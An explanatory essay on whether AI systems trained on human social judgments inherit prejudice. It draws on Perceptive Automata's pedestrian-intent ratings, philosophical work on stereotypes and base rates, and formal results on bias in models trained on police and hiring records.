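# Whether AI That Imitates Human Social Judgment Inherits Human Prejudice

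## Training machines on people's intuitions about other people

Perceptive Automata was a Boston-area software company that tried to give self-driving cars something like a human driver's sense of other people. Researchers from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 2016. The company showed people short clips of street life, asked them what the person in the clip meant to do or had noticed, and trained a neural network (a program with very many adjustable numerical weights) to predict their answers. According to Insurance Journal's *It's Not Easy to Teach Robot Drivers to Think Like Humans* (2018), hundreds of people of varied ages, regions and driving experience had by then looked at thousands of clips and images.

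Those viewers supplied social judgments, which are opinions about another person's intentions, character or likely behaviour, often formed quickly from appearance and context. Recruiters form them about applicants and police officers form them about strangers, and developers have built software based on those judgments too. A driver may be very good at reading posture and still expect worse of some kinds of people than they deserve, and a system that learns to answer as the driver would may pick up both the skill and the prejudice.

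### Why engineers wanted opinions

Sam Anthony, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, gave the reasons in an essay for Quartz. He had filmed a calm intersection without traffic signals near his old laboratory at Harvard. In 30 seconds of video, he counted more than 45 moments when one person guessed what was in another's mind: that driver won't yield, that cyclist doesn't know I'm here, nobody jaywalks while walking a dog. Drivers make these guesses after looking for only a few hundred milliseconds. Anthony argued that they are good at it but cannot explain how they do it, so an engineer has no rule to write down.

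When nobody can write a rule for a task, developers usually let the software learn from examples. Each example needs a label, which is the answer the system learns to predict. Trees are easy to label, since a picture either has a tree in it or doesn't, but nobody has a set of correct answers for what pedestrians are thinking. Anthony therefore took "humans as the model for ideal performance" and used what observers believe as the label.

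His evidence that people deserve this trust is weaker than he made it sound. He cited the Sally-Anne task, in which children work out that a doll will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see another doll move it. That task does show skill. But he also cited the Heider-Simmel film, in which two triangles and a circle move about a screen and viewers see them as villains and victims. The shapes have no intentions, so the film shows that people readily attribute states of mind, but not that they do so accurately.

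### From video clip to prediction

The company's patent, *System and method of predicting human interaction with vehicles* (2023), lays out the procedure. A camera on a vehicle films the street. The operators pull out frames or short segments, draw a box around one person, and join the frames into a short loop. They can change the order or speed of the frames, which changes how much motion a viewer has to go on. They can also blur the picture, lay bars across it or strip out its colour, to steer viewers towards the parts that matter for the prediction. (The same tools could hide a pedestrian's face or skin, though the patent gives that as no part of their purpose.)

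Viewers come from crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The sample instructions tell them to pretend they are driving and to "answer as quickly as you can". They then mark a scale or drag a slider to show, for example, how likely it is that the cyclist in the box intends to ride into their path. Viewers mainly rate intention and awareness, but the patent also lists personality, tiredness and aggressiveness as things they might rate. Stereotypes are much more likely to affect a judgment of whether a man looks aggressive than of whether he has noticed a car. The system may also record how long each viewer took and give faster answers more weight, so the design tends to favour rushed judgments over considered ones.

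The next step is to summarize the answers for each clip using their average and measures of spread. The spread matters because ten viewers who all answer "maybe" produce the same average as ten who split evenly between "certainly" and "certainly not", and a careful driver would want to distinguish the two cases. In Axios' *Self-driving cars need to be better mind readers*, Sid Misra, the chief executive, similarly said that people disagree about what a pedestrian will do and that this ambiguity should affect how the car behaves.

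Training then works as it does for most neural networks. For each clip *x*, the network produces numbers *f(x)*, which should match *s(x)*, the statistics of the viewers' answers. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the gap between *f(x)* and *s(x)*, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over the whole collection. Engineers then test the network by comparing its output with viewers' ratings of clips held back from training.

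A perfect score means perfect agreement with the viewers, because the training doesn't use what the pedestrian did after the clip ended. Anthony says openly in *Autonomous vehicle progress is stalling because AI sees pedestrians as black boxes* that the software estimates what 500 people in the car would say if asked whether that pedestrian wants to cross. The patent describes the output as "an indirect prediction of the actual state of mind of the road user". The training tests whether the network matches the viewers, but not whether the viewers are right about the pedestrian.

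### What became of the company

Toyota and Hyundai were among the investors who put $16 million into Perceptive Automata in 2018. A joint project with Volvo Trucks followed, which *Trucks with INTUITION* (Blanco, 2019) described as a test of whether a machine can tell that a pedestrian is about to cross. Misra expected the technology to appear in cars' driver-assistance systems by 2024, according to Xconomy's *Perceptive Automata Uses Neuroscience to Help AVs Predict Intent*. But the company closed in 2022 after failing to complete its next round of funding, according to *Perceptive Automata shuts down after funding dries up* (Crowe, 2022). Anthony told a podcast that the makers of self-driving cars had large prediction teams of their own, which saw his company as a competitor, though he allowed that someone at one of those firms might say it had not provided enough value. Under either explanation,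 the closure is poor evidence about whether the method worked.

After the business closed, a Texas company called Perceptive Automata LLC sued Tesla over the patents in July 2025 and again that December. ExParte's summary of the December complaint, *Perceptive Automata LLC v. Tesla Inc*, covers five patents and an allegation that Tesla's more than 1,000 data labellers, who annotate its video, describe road users' states of mind. According to the summary, Tesla could answer that a label such as "stopped_traffic" records a fact about a vehicle, not a judgment about anyone's mind. By August 2026 the US patent office had agreed to hear five challenges that Tesla brought against the patents, according to GreyB's *Perceptive Automata competitive analysis*.

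### Opinion, behaviour and treatment

The difference between labelling a fact and labelling an opinion matters well beyond patent law. Suppose a man stands at a crossing without traffic lights, looking at his phone, while a car approaches. Of 100 viewers, 70 say he means to cross, but of 100 men filmed in the same position, 40 step out. Suppose also that the local rule requires drivers to stop for anyone waiting at a crossing, however likely that person is to step out.

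An engineer could train a system to predict what observers think of the man (70 in 100), to predict what he will in fact do (40 in 100), or to decide how the car ought to treat him (stop). The engineer can learn observers' opinions from a survey and the man's behaviour by waiting to see what happens. The right treatment comes from law or ethics, so collecting more video will not supply it.

Prejudice affects each system differently. Suppose viewers wrongly think that young men in hoods are reckless. Repeating that mistake is scored as correct in a system that predicts opinion, but as wrong in one that predicts behaviour, at least if the records of behaviour are sound. A system that applies the rule about crossings does not use the viewers' belief, though whoever wrote the rule may have been prejudiced too.

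Perceptive Automata's documents conflate opinion with behaviour. In its patent, the company promises to "predict actual pedestrian behavior" but measures accuracy against ratings. Somebody could at least check the film to see which pedestrians crossed, but no such check is available for other judgments. *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning* (McCurrie, Beletti and colleagues, 2016), which Anthony co-wrote, describes networks trained to predict how trustworthy, dominant and intelligent a face looks. Visitors to TestMyBrain.org, a website for psychological tests, rated 6,300 photographs from 1 to 7, with about 32 ratings per face for trustworthiness and about 16 for IQ. The researchers declined to call their results "accuracy", reasoning that there was no true answer to compare them with.

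The raters agreed closely with one another. When McCurrie and colleagues compared average trustworthiness ratings from two separate groups of people, the *R*² was 0.93, which means that one group's averages accounted for 93% of the variation in the other's. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) gives much lower figures for the networks, 0.43 for trustworthiness and 0.51 for dominance. The raters were clearly responding to something in the pictures, but their agreement doesn't show whether they detected something real about the people or shared a stereotype. In one of the paper's illustrations, the networks gave similar scores to Julian Assange and to Benedict Cumberbatch, the actor who played him in a film. Their resemblance is enough to explain the similar scores, and an employer could learn nothing from it about either man's honesty.

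### Three ways to build the system

The car in the earlier example has to decide whether to give way to the man with the phone. Its makers have broadly three ways to get it to make that decision.

Imitation learning means training a system to give the answer or take the action that a person would in the same situation. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define it using a set of recorded pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is a situation and *a* is what the expert did in it. From these pairs, the system approximates the expert's policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in every situation. For the car, each pair would hold a scene at a crossing and a label, "gave way" or "drove on". Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call a single recorded choice like this a hard label, as opposed to a soft label such as "80% right, 20%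 left". Perceptive Automata's labels were soft because they kept the spread of answers, and they recorded judgments rather than actions. Training on judgments is still imitation, and a system that imitates is generally not meant to do better than the people it copies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that flawed experts can put bias and errors into the data.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer the goals that would explain the drivers' behaviour, then has the system pursue those goals. They are expressed as a reward function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is for an agent. Suppose that giving way delays a driver by four seconds, and that she does it when the chance of hitting someone would otherwise be one in 1,000 but not when it is one in 100,000. If she is weighing delay against danger, she must consider a collision worse than 4,000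 seconds of delay (4 ÷ 1/1,000) but less bad than 400,000 (4 ÷ 1/100,000). More recordings would narrow the range. A car can use the finished reward function to choose what to do at crossings that no driver in the data met, and may choose better than they would have. But the calculation is only right if she judged the danger correctly. If she thought a collision was a tenth as likely as it was, the reward function will treat a collision as only a tenth as bad as she considers it.

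In normative specification, the makers state how people ought to be treated, as a rule, constraint or written principle, and build or train the system to comply, instead of having it copy drivers' habits. For example, a car might have to give way to anyone waiting at a marked crossing, whoever they are. In the ethics paper *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, Gibea and Uszkai (2026) note that engineers can write moral rules into a car as constraints on its actions, or write a concern for consequences into the objective that it optimises. They observe that the hard part is knowing what the rules should be. They also object that copying human driving from end to end comes without an ethical framework to guide engineers.

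Real systems mix these methods. A car could imitate viewers' judgments to guess whether the man has noticed it, then follow a fixed rule about crossings. The two steps are becoming harder to distinguish from outside because designers increasingly use one model instead of separate stages. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes models that go straight from sensor data to actions, decisions or predicted outcomes. Such a model can act without ever expressing its judgment about the pedestrian as a number that someone could inspect.

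### Whether prejudice will be copied, and whether it may be

Prejudice is an unjustified negative attitude towards people, or unjustifiably worse treatment of them, because of their group. Researchers can test whether a given system copies it by showing the system pedestrians who differ only in their apparent group and comparing its answers with those of the people it learned from. Field studies can similarly measure whether drivers stop as often for one group as for another.

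Finding out whether a system copies human prejudice does not settle the ethical question of whether it should be allowed to. A psychologist who studies how the public stereotypes faces wants a network that reproduces those stereotypes faithfully, which is probably harmless in a laboratory. Using the same network to recruit staff would be hard to excuse. A system can also be unfair without copying anyone's prejudice. For example, a self-driving car that has learned nothing from people's opinions might drive on whenever the measured chance of a pedestrian stepping out is low. If older people tend to hang back at the kerb, the car will keep them waiting longer than others.

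Perceptive Automata found that it had to allow for regional differences, according to Insurance Journal, because jaywalking is common in New York and almost unknown in some other places. Few people would object to a car that expects more jaywalking in New York than in Tokyo, but many would object if it expected more in one part of New York than another, or from one sort of New Yorker, even though it would be using the same kind of statistic. Even if better data showed that the difference in behaviour was real, it would not settle whether the car may act on it.

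Gibea and Uszkai discuss a proposal for joining the two questions. The proposal is to collect people's moral intuitions, work out which are reliable and which are arbitrary reactions, and then settle the remaining conflicts by political deliberation. Sorting the intuitions is the difficult step because it requires a standard for telling a sound intuition from a prejudice, and the intuitions cannot supply that standard.

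## When a judgment about a person is prejudiced

A driver slows down beside a child because children dart into the road. A woman crosses the street to avoid a young man walking towards her. A guard follows a customer around a shop. All three may be acting on a belief about a group, but many people would call the guard prejudiced and hardly anyone would say that of the driver. Anyone who trains a system on judgments like these needs a way to tell the three cases apart.

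### Stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, true or false, that someone applies to its members. The careful driver is using one. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, argues that everyone needs such shortcuts, because the world is too complicated to take in case by case and any one encounter reveals only a few of a thing's features. Prejudice is unjustified by definition, but it doesn't require a false belief. A person may have every fact about a group right and still exclude its members from his social circle, according to *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, Hear This Idea's summary of an interview with the Cambridge philosopher.

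An implicit bias is an association between a group and a trait that comes to mind automatically, even in someone who sincerely rejects it. Psychologists look for it with the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. In one round, participants sort White faces with positive words and Black faces with negative ones, and in another round the pairings switch. Gendler reports that most American participants sort faster when White faces are paired with positive words. The difference in speed shows that the association comes easily, but it doesn't show that the person believes it.

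The economist Gary Becker described taste-based discrimination in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). A person who discriminates in this way treats a group worse because he prefers to, whatever the evidence about the individual. Becker measured this preference in money. For example, an employer who pays $20 an hour might dislike a group enough to act as though each member cost him $23. He would then turn away a member whose work is worth $22 an hour, and lose $2 an hour by doing so.

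Edmund Phelps, in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), and Kenneth Arrow, in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), explained how unequal treatment can arise without any dislike. In statistical discrimination, someone treats individuals differently because of a real or believed average difference between their groups. Phelps's employer sees a test score that measures ability imperfectly, so he mixes it with the average for the applicant's group:

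estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. If *w* is 0.5 and two applicants both score 70, the estimate is 65 for the one whose group averages 60 and 60 for the one whose group averages 50. Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, since people have less reason to pay for training if employers expect them to be unskilled.

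People with these two motives respond differently to better information. If a landlord turns away an applicant with a foreign name because he expects late rent, seeing five years of prompt payments should change his mind, but it won't if he simply dislikes foreigners.

Training data rarely contain that sort of follow-up. The label records that the landlord refused or that the guard followed someone, but not why. The kind of label also matters. Disliking a group would probably have had little effect on how Perceptive Automata's viewers answered, because someone who dislikes a group can still see that one of its members is about to step off the kerb. Such dislike would be more likely to show up in recordings of whether drivers stopped.

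### One thief in a thousand, or two

Beliefs about groups are often about base rates, meaning how common a trait or behaviour is in a group. Suppose 1 in 1,000 shoppers from group A steal, and 2 in 1,000 from group B. Shoppers from B are then twice as likely to steal, but a guard who stops everyone from B for that reason will stop 998 innocent people for every two thieves.

He may also miss most of the thieves. If the shop has 9,000 customers from A and 1,000 from B, nine of the 11 thieves belong to A, the group he isn't watching.

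The base rate can still be useful. If the guard could stop only 1,000 people and knew nothing else about them, he would catch two thieves in B and one in A. Searching people who are almost certainly innocent can also sometimes be justified. Airports search everyone, though far fewer than one passenger in 1,000 carries a bomb, because a bomb would do so much harm and all the passengers share the burden.

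What the example does give is the price of the guard's policy. On accurate figures, stopping all of B and none of A makes sense only if catching one thief is worth troubling at least 499 innocent people (998 ÷ 2) but no more than 999. A guard who would reject that price if someone put it to him must be overestimating how much B steals, or caring less about the trouble he causes its members. (Economists have built a formal model of the biased searcher on similar reasoning.)

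He would do much better by watching what people do. Suppose that half of all thieves put an item in their own bag before reaching the till, and that 1 in 100 honest shoppers absent-mindedly do the same. Among 1,000 shoppers from A, an average of 0.5 thieves and about ten honest people would do this, so a shopper from A who does it has a 4.8% chance of being a thief, compared with 9.1% for one from B. Seeing the item go into the bag multiplies the chance that a shopper is a thief by more than 45, while knowing that the shopper is from B rather than A only about doubles it.

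The doubling still matters. A guard who steps in whenever the chance of theft passes 8% will challenge shoppers from B for something he lets shoppers from A do, even though his arithmetic is correct. The fact that thieves are rare does not settle whether he may treat the two groups differently.

Suspicion is unjustified when a person puts the chance of wrongdoing higher than all his evidence supports, or when he acts on a chance too small to warrant what he does to the other person. A guard who thinks one B shopper in ten is a thief has his facts wrong. A guard who challenges B shoppers when the chance of theft is 2%, but A shoppers only when it is 10%, may have his facts right, but he is holding B to a harsher standard, and that is prejudice too. A guard with accurate figures and the same threshold for both groups does neither, which is why people disagree about whether he is prejudiced.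 In practice, he would also have to ask where his figures came from, since guards who watch B shoppers more closely will catch more of the thieves among them, and crime records can be skewed in the same way.

### The "Intelligent Bayesian"

People who defend racial suspicion often present it as arithmetic. The economist Walter Williams called someone who reasons this way an "Intelligent Bayesian", after Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The legal scholar Jody Armour has criticised this defence on several grounds, including that people who use it tend to get the arithmetic wrong.

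Armour's example is an argument by the philosopher Michael Levin about a jogger who sees a young Black man ahead on a dark running track. Levin wrote that about one Black man in four goes to prison for a felony at some time, so the jogger should put the chance that this man is a felon at 25%. He thought it rational to trust a White man in the same place, for whom he put the chance at 2% to 3.5%. But a felony need not be violent, and the jogger is worried about violence. Armour pointed out that 1.86% of Black men were arrested for violent crimes in 1994, which is below the level at which Levin would trust a stranger. The comparison is rough, because it sets one year's arrests against imprisonment at any time in a man's life. Still, Levin used the wrong figure, and the chance that this man will attack this jogger tonight is far smaller than either 25% or 1.86%.

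Armour also objects to counting the same fact twice. Some defenders say they use race only as a stand-in for poverty, which they can't observe. If so, a walker who is already nervous because the neighbourhood is poor has taken poverty into account, and shouldn't become more nervous when he sees that the man behind him is Black. This argument works only as far as race adds no information beyond what the neighbourhood gives, which has to be checked case by case.

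Armour also objected, in an article that Gardiner quotes in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, that race-based predictions disrespect people's autonomy by "reducing people to predictable objects". This objection would apply even if the statistics were perfect. But it seems too broad, since predicting that a child will run into the road also treats the child as predictable. Armour argues more convincingly that whether it is reasonable to act on a belief depends on both how likely the belief is to be right and what happens if it is wrong.

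### When the odds favour the stereotype

Some base rates are large, and ignoring them can be a serious mistake. Gendler takes an example from a CIA training text. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports that a Cambodian jet attacked him, in an area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese and 15% Cambodian. Most people put the chance that he is right well above 50%. But out of 100 jets, he would identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones correctly and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of his 29 reports of Cambodian jets would be right, or 41%.

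Gendler compares this with an incident involving the historian John Hope Franklin in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was one of very few Black members and nearly all of the many attendants were Black men. A White woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. She was wrong and insulting, but she had not neglected the base rate, since most of the Black men at the club were attendants.

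Four claims about the case are each plausible, but they can't all be true. First, the woman's evidence made it very probable that Franklin was an attendant. Second, it is rational to believe what one's evidence makes very probable. Third, she wronged Franklin by believing it. Fourth, being rational never requires anyone to wrong another person.

Gendler concludes that in a society with real differences between racial groups, it appears "impossible to be both rational and equitable". People who refuse to take in the base rates lose information. She cites insurance experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, in which participants accepted higher premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that risk was correlated with the neighbourhood's racial make-up. Most of them, liberals especially, then rejected the same figures. For people who do take in the base rates,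 the associations come to mind automatically and take effort to suppress. In studies by Jennifer Richeson, White students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black student than after talking to a White one, and they did worst if they had shown strong associations on the Implicit Association Test.

*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues that people can escape these problems. Not every association a person has absorbed becomes active, so people can arrange their surroundings to avoid triggering them. That may help with wandering attention, but it doesn't settle what the guard should do with an accurate figure in front of him.

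Others deny that a high probability is always enough for belief. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, distinguishes between thinking a claim likely and accepting it, which means no longer allowing for the chance that it is false. Bolinger thinks a person may accept a claim if the remaining doubt wouldn't change what she ought to do, given how bad a mistake would be, or if her evidence is of a kind that lets her set the doubt aside. Eyewitness evidence can let her do this, but statistics can't. A court could reasonably hold the Blue Bus Company liable for an accident because a witness who is right 80% of the time saw a blue bus, but not merely because the company owns 90% of the buses in town. A court that relied on market share would make the same company pay for every unexplained accident.

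At the Cosmos Club, the woman could save a minute by not waiting for someone in uniform. Her mistake was a fairly small affront on its own. But many other people make the same mistake about Black Americans, and in Bolinger's view these mistakes add up to a real loss of standing and opportunity, so even a small chance of adding to them outweighs the minute saved. Bolinger's account also explains why some similar guesses are harmless. If Franklin had come to a costume party dressed as an attendant, he could hardly have complained about being taken for one, since he chose the uniform and everyone knows what it means. And if a guest takes him for an attendant from across the room, but will see whether he has a nameplate before she speaks to him, she risks only a wasted walk.

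Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, holds that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Her example is a waiter named Spencer, who has read studies finding that Black diners tip less on average and therefore expects a poor tip from a Black diner. Basu asks readers to assume from the start that Spencer wrongs the diner, so the example will not persuade anyone who doubts it. Her *Radical Moral Encroachment* proposes that the amount of evidence a belief needs can depend on what is morally at stake. Sarah Moss, as Gardiner describes her view, objects even to the milder belief that the diner will *probably* tip badly, if the believer forgets that this diner may differ from a randomly chosen member of the group.

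Gardiner defends the idea that only evidence can justify a belief, and argues that the woman's evidence was weaker than it looks. At most, the statistics supported the belief that Franklin was probably an attendant. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, a careful person concludes only that the dead bird was probably yellow. The woman also overlooked other evidence. The attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, he was 80 years old, and he was behaving like a man entertaining friends. He belonged to the group "Black men at the Cosmos Club", but also to the group "people here who are not in uniform", which was a much better guide to whether he was an attendant. On this account, her moral failing and her failure of reasoning both came from noticing his race and little else.

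Gardiner also thinks that letting moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs leads to odd results. A person picked at random from the world's population probably has brown eyes, and it is harmless to believe so. Brown-eyed people make up an even larger share of prisoners, so the same belief about a random prisoner has better support. But imprisonment is morally serious, so on this view the better-supported belief would need more evidence. Bolinger's version seems to escape this objection because it sets the standard by the harm of acting on a mistake, and a mistake about a prisoner's eye colour harms nobody.

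Gardiner's argument is convincing about the Cosmos Club, where better evidence was in plain view. It is weaker when there is no better evidence, as when a consultant sees a woman's name on a staff list at a firm where nearly all the women are administrative assistants. Gardiner would allow him a tentative belief that she is one too, if he gives it up readily. In practice, that is close to what Bolinger allows the guest who will see the nameplate in time.

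One can also deny that unequal treatment always wrongs someone. Sesardić (2018), in *Is Racial Profiling a Legitimate Strategy in the Fight against Violent Crime?*, argues that racial profiling is sometimes rational and, in some circumstances, morally permissible. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026), however, argues that a profile can at best help show that someone committed a certain type of crime, never that he committed this one, at this time and place. This is a strong objection to accusing a shopper because of his group, but a weaker objection to watching him, because a guard deciding where to look is not yet claiming that anyone has stolen anything.

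Much of this dispute takes a different form when a machine makes the judgment. A network that gives a 9% chance of theft estimates a probability without accepting that the shopper is a thief. Somebody still has to choose the probability at which an alarm sounds, and Bolinger's questions about the harm mistakes cause and who repeatedly suffers it apply to that choice. Gardiner's questions apply earlier, to whether the 9% reflects all the evidence available from the camera.

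### Accurate but misapplied

A true generalisation can also mislead people who don't know why it is true. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far one can rely on it in new cases. Hear This Idea illustrates the difference with Dalmatians. Suppose most Dalmatians in Britain are infertile. Someone who hears this might advise a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed. But the dogs are infertile because their owners have had them spayed, so the statistic is not a reliable guide to whether an unspayed dog is fertile.

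The same thing could happen with the shoppers. If B's higher rate of theft comes from poverty, it will not hold for B's well-off members, or in a town where B is no poorer than A. People often mistake such a figure for part of a group's nature. Hear This Idea also warns against the opposite error, since old people would still sprint more slowly than young people even if nobody expected them to be slower.

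This matters for trained systems because a network can learn that two things go together without learning why. Measuring its accuracy in the town that supplied its data would not reveal the problem, so its makers would have to test it somewhere the suspected cause is absent.

### Which inferences a machine could keep

These arguments suggest some questions to ask about any inference from a group to a person. Is the generalisation true, and will it hold where the machine will be used? Does knowing the person's group still improve the prediction after the machine has used everything it can observe about the individual? Who is harmed when the prediction is wrong, and are the same people harmed repeatedly? Would the machine treat someone from another group the same way if the predicted probability were the same?

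A car could keep the rule about children. Small children are impulsive in most places, and the car can infer something from a child's age that it may not be able to infer from posture. If the child stays on the pavement, the rule has delayed the driver by a few seconds without harming the child. A machine could also keep inferences from signals people choose to give, such as assuming that someone in a shop's uniform works there.

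The machine should drop the guard's habit of following customers because of their group. What a customer does with his hands is far better evidence, and the mistake harms innocent customers, probably in the next shop as well. The machine should also drop any rate that is exaggerated or taken from a place where the causes differ, and any rule that requires less evidence to suspect members of one group. Deleting customers' group from the data will not be enough if the machine can still use a proxy, a recorded feature such as a postcode or name that carries information about group membership.

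People disagree about cases where the figures are accurate, group membership still adds information, and the people the machine judges bear the harm from its errors. The shopper from B with an item in her bag and insurance premiums based on neighbourhood risk are both examples. The woman who crosses the street is harder to place. She has a few seconds to decide, may be badly hurt if she guesses wrong, and does the young man very little harm, though he may meet the same reaction every evening. People might well excuse her and still object to a delivery robot that avoided young men on every street in the city, because the robot's maker had time to look for better evidence and would be imposing the whole pattern of avoidance at once. Someone following Gardiner's approach would question how the robot uses an accurate estimate but not the estimate itself, whereas Moss could object to the estimate.

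## Copying decisions and predicting outcomes

Suppose a police force records whom its officers searched and what they found. A developer could use those records to train a model that predicts whom an officer would search, or one that predicts who is carrying something illegal. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that the model that predicts searches reproduces the officers' prejudice, as critics often warn any model trained on such records will ("bias in, bias out"). They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the model that predicts contraband assigns lower risk to a group's members the more prejudiced the officers were against that group.

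### The biased officer

An officer in Rambachan and Roth's model knows a person's recorded features *X*, such as age and the time and place of the stop. He knows the person's group *R*, which is 1 for the group he disfavours and 0 for everyone else. He also notices cues *U* that never reach the database, such as how the person is behaving. *Y* is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and every search costs him *c*. Searching someone from the disfavoured group brings him an extra payoff τ (tau), which makes him a taste-based discriminator in Becker's sense. He therefore searches whenever

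E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* − τ*R*

The left-hand side is the chance of contraband given everything he can see. If *c* is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, he searches people from group A when that chance is at least 30%, and people from group B when it is at least 20%.

The developer's records leave out the cues the officer saw, and they show whether someone had contraband only if an officer searched him. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described this second problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker chose to search, hire or admit. A bank, for example, finds out who repays only among the people it lent to. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) says medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called verification bias, which arises because doctors send only some patients for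 the test that settles a diagnosis. Carmakers mostly avoid selective labels because a camera films pedestrians whether or not anyone expected them to cross, although the car's own speed may have kept them on the kerb.

### One set of searches, three possible labels

Suppose true risk is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 in both groups, so that 25% of each group carry contraband. Suppose also that only the officer's cues, not the recorded features, help identify who is risky.

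With a threshold of 0.3, the officer searches 40% of A (0.2 ÷ 0.5). Those people's average risk is 0.4, the midpoint of 0.3 and 0.5, so he finds contraband on 40% of them. With a threshold of 0.2, he searches 60% of B and finds contraband on 35% of the people he searches. He therefore finds contraband on 16% of everyone in A (0.4 × 0.4) and 21% of everyone in B (0.6 × 0.35).

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for A | Score for B | Group that looks riskier |
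|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the officer searches | Everyone | 40% | 60% | B |
| Whether the person has contraband | People searched | 40% | 35% | A |
| Whether the officer searches and finds contraband | Everyone | 16% | 21% | B |
| True risk | | 25% | 25% | Neither |

A developer creates the third label by filling the gaps in the data, counting everyone the officer left alone as innocent. This makes B look riskier only because the officer scrutinized B more. Rambachan and Roth note that the practice is common in some medical applications.

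A fixed cut-off can turn these differences into much larger ones. If the police search everyone the decision model scores above 50%, they will search all of B and none of A, which is far more lopsided than the officer's own searches. If they use the contraband model with a cut-off of 38%, they will search all of A and none of B. Neither policy makes sense, because the two groups are equally risky.

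Rambachan and Roth's three theorems show that the direction of these effects does not depend on the numbers in the example. To see why B's scores fall when the model predicts contraband among searched people, take members of B with the same recorded features. Call their average risk μ, and write each person's risk as μ + *V*, where *V* is the part that only the officer's cues reveal. He searches those for whom *V* is at least *c* − τ − μ, so the average risk among the people he searches is

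μ + E[*V* | *V* ≥ *c* − τ − μ]

As τ grows, the bar for the other group drops. The officer starts searching people with a lower *V* than anyone he searched before, which lowers the average. The bar for A does not contain τ, so A's scores do not change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The proofs for the other two labels are shorter. The search rate for B is the share of its members above the bar, and lowering a bar can only let more people in. Each person it lets in has some chance of carrying contraband, so the share whom the officer searches and catches can only rise too. With either label, the model inherits the bias. (Strictly, all three theorems allow for no change, since there may be nobody between the old bar and the new one.)

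If τ were 0.3 in the example, the officer would search everyone in B. The model of contraband would then score B at 25%, which is correct, and A at 40%, which is much too high. His prejudice would have produced complete records of B, but he would have searched a great many people who had no contraband.

Bias reversal means that B's scores are lower than they would have been if an unprejudiced officer had done the searches. The model is not necessarily fair, because B's scores can still be higher than B's true risk, as 35% is here, and they could also be higher than A's scores if the groups differed in other ways.

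### Fewer labels instead of more

An employer who is prejudiced against a group hires fewer of its members, so he has fewer performance records for that group, but a model trained on those records can still end up favoring it. Suppose each applicant's chance of doing the job well is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both group A and group B, and a manager hires from A at 0.5 and above but from B only at 0.7 and above. His hires from A succeed 75% of the time and those from B 85% of the time, so the model will score B's future applicants higher.

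Prejudice brought B's scores closer to the truth in the police example, but here it moves them further from the true average of 50%. The error happens to help B. By the same logic, a manager who lowered the standard for a group to help it would leave records that lower the scores of its later applicants.

Overrating a group also costs an employer money. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared a model that predicts whether applicants are qualified with one that predicts hiring decisions, when a prejudiced manager had produced the data on disadvantaged applicants. Predicting qualification is more profitable up to a certain level of past prejudice, beyond which copying the decisions is more profitable. The likely reason is that a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of the group, and a model trained on their success expects too much of the rest of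 the group. An employer with badly prejudiced records could therefore have a financial reason to keep the prejudice.

### How much of an evaluator's prejudice comes through

Many employers train models on past hiring decisions because every applicant received one. Perceptive Automata's ratings had the same advantage, since viewers could rate any clip. The drawback is that a model trained on either kind of data learns to predict people's judgments rather than outcomes.

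In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much prejudice a model picks up in this way. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as correct. They then made the scores unfair by adding an average of *b* points for men and subtracting the same amount for women. They trained a model on the altered scores, using text embeddings (long lists of numbers that summarise a document) of each applicant's essays, CV, references and transcripts. The model's input had no field for gender.

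To test the model, Isley and colleagues had language models rewrite each application so that the applicant appeared to be a man or a woman, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. They showed that the average advantage from appearing male should be

baseline gap + 2*b* × *d*

where *d* is how much the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the embeddings, that the applicant is a man. It turned out to be 91 percentage points, so nearly all of the added prejudice came through. When *b* was 2.5, women almost disappeared from the top 20% of applicants.

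A model trained on the original scores favoured women slightly, with a baseline gap of −0.67 points. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings left out some relevant facts about applicants and that gender served as a proxy for them. If so, a model can treat men and women differently even when nobody has tampered with the labels.

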